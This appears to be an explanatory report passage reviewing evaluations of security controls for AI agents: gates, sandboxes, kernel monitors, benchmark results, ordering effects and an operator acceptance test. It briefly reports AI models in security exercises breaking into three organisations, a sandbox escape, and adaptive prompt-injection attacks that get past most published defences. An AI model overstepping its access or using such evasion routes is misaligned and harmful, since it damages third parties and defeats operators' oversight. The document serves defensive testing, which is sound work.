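Combining the other placements doesn't help, because these paths cross none of them. A kernel control can check four of the five, including scheduled jobs if it monitors the right events. It cannot check a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory, but the harness's own checks cover that case. Most of the products the developers classified use the placements with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

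The running example involves two of the 15 paths. The first is starting a separate program to run the tests. *guardscope* counts this path as checked by the harness because the harness decided whether to allow the command, even though the harness never received the script's request for the customer file. The second is the script's connection to the outside server. The harness's checks miss this connection, but a network block prevents it and a kernel control can check it.

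A kernel control that checks 13 of the 15 paths doesn't necessarily check 87% of what an agent does, because the paths aren't equally common or dangerous. The developers drew up the list in discussion with two language models, and another team might divide the paths differently.

### The same score with no action in common

To test the designs, the developers replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness without a language model, so every run was the same. These actions exercise only four of the 15 paths. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what took effect, and the developers compared its record with each control's log.

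In the test, the harness and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or opened network connections.

The kernel run used ActPlane, which checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed the seven tool calls and one network message of a kind it doesn't monitor. The two arrangements therefore had the same score but checked entirely different actions, so a vendor's coverage figure means little without a list of the actions covered. Running both should cover 14 of the 15, although nobody tried it.

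ActPlane's result is also well below what the table suggests, because the derivation assumes that a kernel control checks both kinds of tool call in the test. The developers treat 13 as an upper limit for the kernel position, since a real control checks only the events it is connected to. The control must also load, and ActPlane's programs failed to load on two other kernel versions the developers tried.

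None of this shows that a control decides correctly. An action counts as checked even if a badly written policy allows it, and one denial in the kernel run is little evidence of how ActPlane would perform against an attacker.

### From 115 successful attacks to nine

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing measures prevention with a benchmark of 313 cases. The main group of attacks contains 122 commands, each a dangerous operation written in a form meant to get past a check. Jing excluded five of them from the headline results because they could not run on any configuration, so the controls get no credit for attacks that would have failed anyway.

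| Configuration | Successful attacks (of 117) | Stopped by this step | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 115 (98.3%) | | | |
| Gate with text rules | 51 (43.6%) | 64 | 54.7 points | 55.7% |
| Full policy layer | 36 (30.8%) | 15 | 12.8 points | 29.4% |
| Full policy layer and sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 27 | 23.1 points | 75.0% |

The absolute reduction is the drop in the share of all 117 attacks that succeed. The relative reduction is the share of the remaining attacks that a step stops. The text rules produce the largest absolute reduction, and the sandbox produces the largest relative reduction. Relative reductions can't be added, so the combined effect comes from multiplying the shares that survive each step: 51/115 × 36/51 × 9/36 = 9/115. After the last step, 7.8% of the originally successful attacks still succeed.

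Moving from text rules to the full policy layer changes several things at once, including the request format the gate accepts and how the system responds to faults, so this test doesn't show which change stopped the 15 attacks.

The figures also depend on how Jing counts uncertain cases. The headline results count the gate's "ask" answers as successful attacks, as if the agent had approved its own request. That is a sensible worst case for an unattended agent, but an attentive person might stop some of those attacks. The rule may also explain an odd result elsewhere in the benchmark. Even with the sandbox, the system permitted 23.0% of openly dangerous operations (consistent with 17 of the 74 in that group), a higher rate than for disguised ones.

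### Why order affects the credit

Many attacks would fail against either of two layers, and each is counted only for the layer that comes first. Jing added the sandbox last, so only the 36 attacks that had passed the policy layer could count toward the sandbox's total.

If the sandbox came first and each layer still made the same decisions, the sandbox would stop at least the 27 attacks it stops now and at most all 106 that the complete system stops. The policy layer would stop the rest of the 106, which could be anywhere from none to 79. Nine attacks would succeed in every case. The actual split is unknown because Jing did not test the sandbox alone on the 117 attacks.

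*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tests two protections separately and together. One divides an email assistant into two agents, so that the agent reading the messages can't send any. The other turns each message into a structured summary before the assistant acts on it. Of 649 attacks that had succeeded against an undefended assistant, 92 succeeded with only the summaries, two with only the divided agent, and none with both.

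| Order in which the protections are added | Attacks stopped by the first | Attacks stopped by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Divided agent, then summaries | 647 | 2 |
| Summaries, then divided agent | 557 | 92 |

The summaries stop either 557 attacks or two, depending only on the order in which the layers are added. An operator deciding whether to keep a layer needs the figure for adding it last, because that is how many more attacks would succeed without it. Removing the summaries would let two more attacks through, and removing the division would let 92 more through.

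These counts may overstate both protections, because the test included only attacks that had already worked once. Language models' responses vary, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second attempt without any defence. The researchers work in a lab at the security company Trend Micro, and they didn't test attacks designed to defeat their system.

### How well the sandbox result holds up

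Jing got the final figure of nine from a set of rules that predict what the sandbox would do, rather than by running all 117 attacks in it. As a check, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of these tests, 28 showed nothing about the sandbox's protection, for example because the command had no effect or the agent refused to run it. Of the other 66 commands, five (7.6%) took effect.

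That matches the predicted 7.7% almost exactly, but only by coincidence, because the prediction for the same 66 commands was 3.0%. Across all 94, the rules predicted that five commands would take effect, but five entirely different commands did. One of these was a real escape, a deletion outside the permitted folder. The rules missed it because they treated any sandbox that blocks writes as also blocking deletions.

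In another test, Jing ran the commands with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of the 88 valid pairs, the command was refused with the sandbox on and executed with it off, and the reverse never happened. The sandbox therefore prevented execution in 51.1% of the pairs, compared with 75.0% of the attacks that reached it in the benchmark.

The policy gate was probably inactive in the on/off test. If so, the 51.1% describes a sandbox working alone, while the 75.0% describes what a sandbox adds behind a gate. Jing's account of the test doesn't mention the gate, and at least 45 commands ran with the sandbox off, whereas the full policy layer let only 36 through in the benchmark. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Jing had rewritten the commands' file paths for the test, which might have changed the gate's decisions.

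Turning the sandbox off also removed an approval step, which refused requests for wider access when nobody was there to grant them. The 45 changes are therefore the combined effect of removing both. The approval step probably accounts for few of them, since it refused only four requests when Jing ran the 94 commands with the sandbox on.

Jing worked alone on one Windows machine and wrote both the system and the tests. The paper has not yet passed peer review. Sandboxes on Linux and macOS work differently, so operators shouldn't expect the same percentages there. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because adding a layer never caused an attack to succeed in the paired comparisons.

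### What the main attack group leaves out

Before adding the sandbox, Jing also tried comparing each file's bytes with the approved bytes just before the file ran. This had no effect on the disguised commands, 36 of which still succeeded. An operator who saw only that result might remove the comparison as useless.

Another group of 31 attacks altered a file or request after approval, or misused the approval itself. Adding the comparison raised the number that the system blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%). In an end-to-end test of seven alterations, two deleted a decoy file before the comparison was added, and none ran afterward. A benchmark tests a control only against the kinds of attack it contains, so an operator needs test cases for every threat that the control is meant to stop.

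The complete system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, a false-denial rate of 11.1%. The original count was 11, but Jing found that five of those tasks only read files, which the real sandbox allows. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%.

The policy layer on its own refused none of the 54. The six refusals happened mainly because the gate allowed work in the project and temporary folders, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. A task could pass the gate and then fail in the sandbox. Matching the two limits would avoid many of these refusals, but widening the sandbox to match the gate might also let more attacks succeed.

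### Instructions in place of enforcement

Jing also tested three models with the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and no other control. Each model judged 150 cases five times, and the table uses its most common answer to each case.

| Control | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
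| Prompt only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| Prompt only, GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Full policy layer and sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The scoring is strict on the models because it counts a request for approval as permission, even though the prompt told them to seek approval. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of its calls across all the cases. The models could have done much better with a careful person answering those requests. However, the gate's "ask" answers also count as permission, and the complete system still permitted far fewer attacks. The difference is large, but the comparison doesn't measure it precisely because the samples differ.

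The models were also inconsistent. Even with the randomness setting at zero, all five answers matched in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An operator who tests a model-based control once may therefore get a different result when repeating the test.

*NOMOS* (2026) compares defences more fairly by using the same model, tasks and attacks for each. In its tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence. Two defences that only changed the prompt reduced the success rate to 36.5% and 31.9%, and the agent still completed almost as many harmless tasks. Removing tools that a task didn't seem to need reduced the success rate to 11.8%, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 79.2% to 58.3%.

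The paper's own gate, which checks each call separately, stopped every attack and lowered completion by 8.3 points. There were only 48 harmless runs per defence, so about four fewer runs were completed with the gate and about ten fewer with tool removal. Tool removal lowers completion more because it applies to the whole task, and the legitimate work may need the same tool as the attack.

### When the attacker can adapt

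All these tests used attacks fixed in advance. A real attacker can revise an attack after it fails, and many earlier defences have failed against attacks revised this way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested twelve published defences that tried to recognise hostile text or make the model ignore it. Most had originally reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

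There is less evidence about gates outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, the gate that checks each tool call against rules, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at the language model that updates Progent's policy, the only part of the gate that text can manipulate. It succeeded 2.6% of the time.

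This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. One of the three applications had no successful attacks even without Progent, which lowers every average. Across the other two, attack success averages about 39% without Progent, 6% with it against fixed attacks, and 4% with it against the adaptive attack. As Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, the new wording may also have made the attack less convincing to the agent, so the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. They used one attack design, a small sample of tasks and no automated optimisation, and the work has not passed peer review. The test also revealed serious drawbacks to using Progent. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

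There is still good reason to expect fixed rules to hold up better than a model's judgement. A gate with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, so an attacker gains nothing by simply repeating it. Repeated attempts against a model may eventually succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

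An attacker must find a harmful action that the fixed rules permit or a route that they don't cover. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted actions. Those attacks are the most worrying kind for an operator whose agent has broad access.

An operator can add a modest adaptive attack to any evaluation. In the web-agent benchmark, the attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and use its responses to revise the attack. The operator should report the adaptive attack's results separately from the fixed tests, along with the number of attempts, because the success rate for one attempt is a poor estimate of how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

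### An acceptance test

An operator can combine the methods in these studies into an acceptance test, and run it before relying on a control and again after each change. For the running example, the operator needs a disposable copy of the system, a dummy customer file containing a unique string, and a test server that isn't approved under the policy. A harmless script then tries to read the file and send the string to the server.

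#### Prove that the control refuses a forbidden action

A wrong assumption about isolation can go unnoticed for months. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), models in Anthropic's security exercises were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the systems connected, and the models broke into three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions. Trying to connect to the internet from inside each environment before the exercises began would probably have exposed the mistake.

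Before each measurement, *guardscope* automatically tries an action that the policy must deny. It continues only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in the log.

A refusal is evidence that a control works only if that control caused it. *False Floors* (2026) examines a published set of agent tests in which some runs had a security policy. The release contains a setting that names the policy but no harness that enforces it, and every configuration turned off the container sandbox. The models may have read the policy and declined to follow the attack. If so, an operator who credited enforcement could lose the protection by changing models.

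Tests should also check that permitted actions succeed, because a broken control may refuse everything. Jing found a programming error that made two kinds of request always fail. The system recorded these failures as denials, so it appeared stricter than it was.

The operator should try the forbidden action both through the agent and directly from a program in the same environment. *Beyond Guardrails*, by Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, compared three versions of one agent environment: a permissive one, one with some of the agent's tools removed, and one that protected a marked file and blocked a test server. In the version with fewer tools, direct attempts still read the file and reached the server every time. When a hostile document told the agent to read the file, the agent succeeded in six of ten runs in both the first and second versions. In the third version, it tried in eight of ten runs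 and never succeeded. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the direct attempts show why removing tools made so little difference, since the file was still accessible without them.

Published ratings cannot replace these attempts. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme that rates 26 products on seven layers of sandbox protection. Nearly all the ratings are based on documentation, but the scheme also includes a program for testing a real sandbox.

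#### Compare the control's log with an independent record

A control's log shows only what the control recorded, so the operator also needs a record that neither the agent nor the control can change, such as kernel sensor events or the test server's log. Kernel events usually don't include message content, so they can show a connection without proving that the script sent the file's contents. The operator can confirm that it did by checking whether the unique string reached the server.

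| Control's log | Independent record | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The action took effect | The control checked the action and permitted it |
| Denied | No effect | The control stopped the action |
| Denied | The action took effect | The denial failed |
| No entry | The action took effect | The action avoided the check, or the log lost the entry |
| No entry | No effect | Something else stopped the action, or it never started |

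The last two rows need investigation. Jing's system lost 9.66% of its log entries when two processes wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did, until Jing changed how the system wrote them. Without that fix, an operator might have concluded that actions with missing log entries had never been checked.

An attack that never starts can also be mistaken for one that a control stopped. In Jing's early sandbox tests, some commands never reached the agent. Silva and colleagues had a similar problem with the version that had fewer tools. In five runs, the agent tried to use the network and never reached the server, but they couldn't tell from the evidence whether a policy had stopped it or the requests were malformed.

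#### Remove one layer at a time

The operator should next repeat the attacks with one layer removed at a time. For a gate, a sandbox and a proxy, this takes four configurations, including the complete one. Comparing the results shows how many attacks each layer stops that the others would miss. Testing every combination would take eight configurations and would also show how much the layers overlap.

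A comparison of controls must keep everything else the same. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) uses one model and one set of 40 scenarios and changes only the form of enforcement. Each scenario ran three times under each form: a prompt alone, an external filter, and checks in the harness. Removing the harness's checks let violations reach the person reading the agent's output. An operator testing a fixed control can avoid the model's variation by replaying recorded actions, but replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal.

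Removing a layer makes the test dangerous, so the test needs a disposable copy. When Jing first ran the attacks without the sandbox, two reached the live installation, and a protected file was lost. A check on that file detected the damage, and Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from the next run.

#### Count false denials

Finally, operators should run the complete system on ordinary work, including tasks that resemble attacks, such as tests that legitimately use the network. They should count denials separately from requests for approval, since frequent requests cause approval fatigue. They should also count tasks that the agent failed to finish after a refusal, even if each refusal followed the policy.

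The number of tasks limits what the operator can conclude. If a system refuses none of 60 legitimate tasks, its actual false-denial rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tasks with no refusals.
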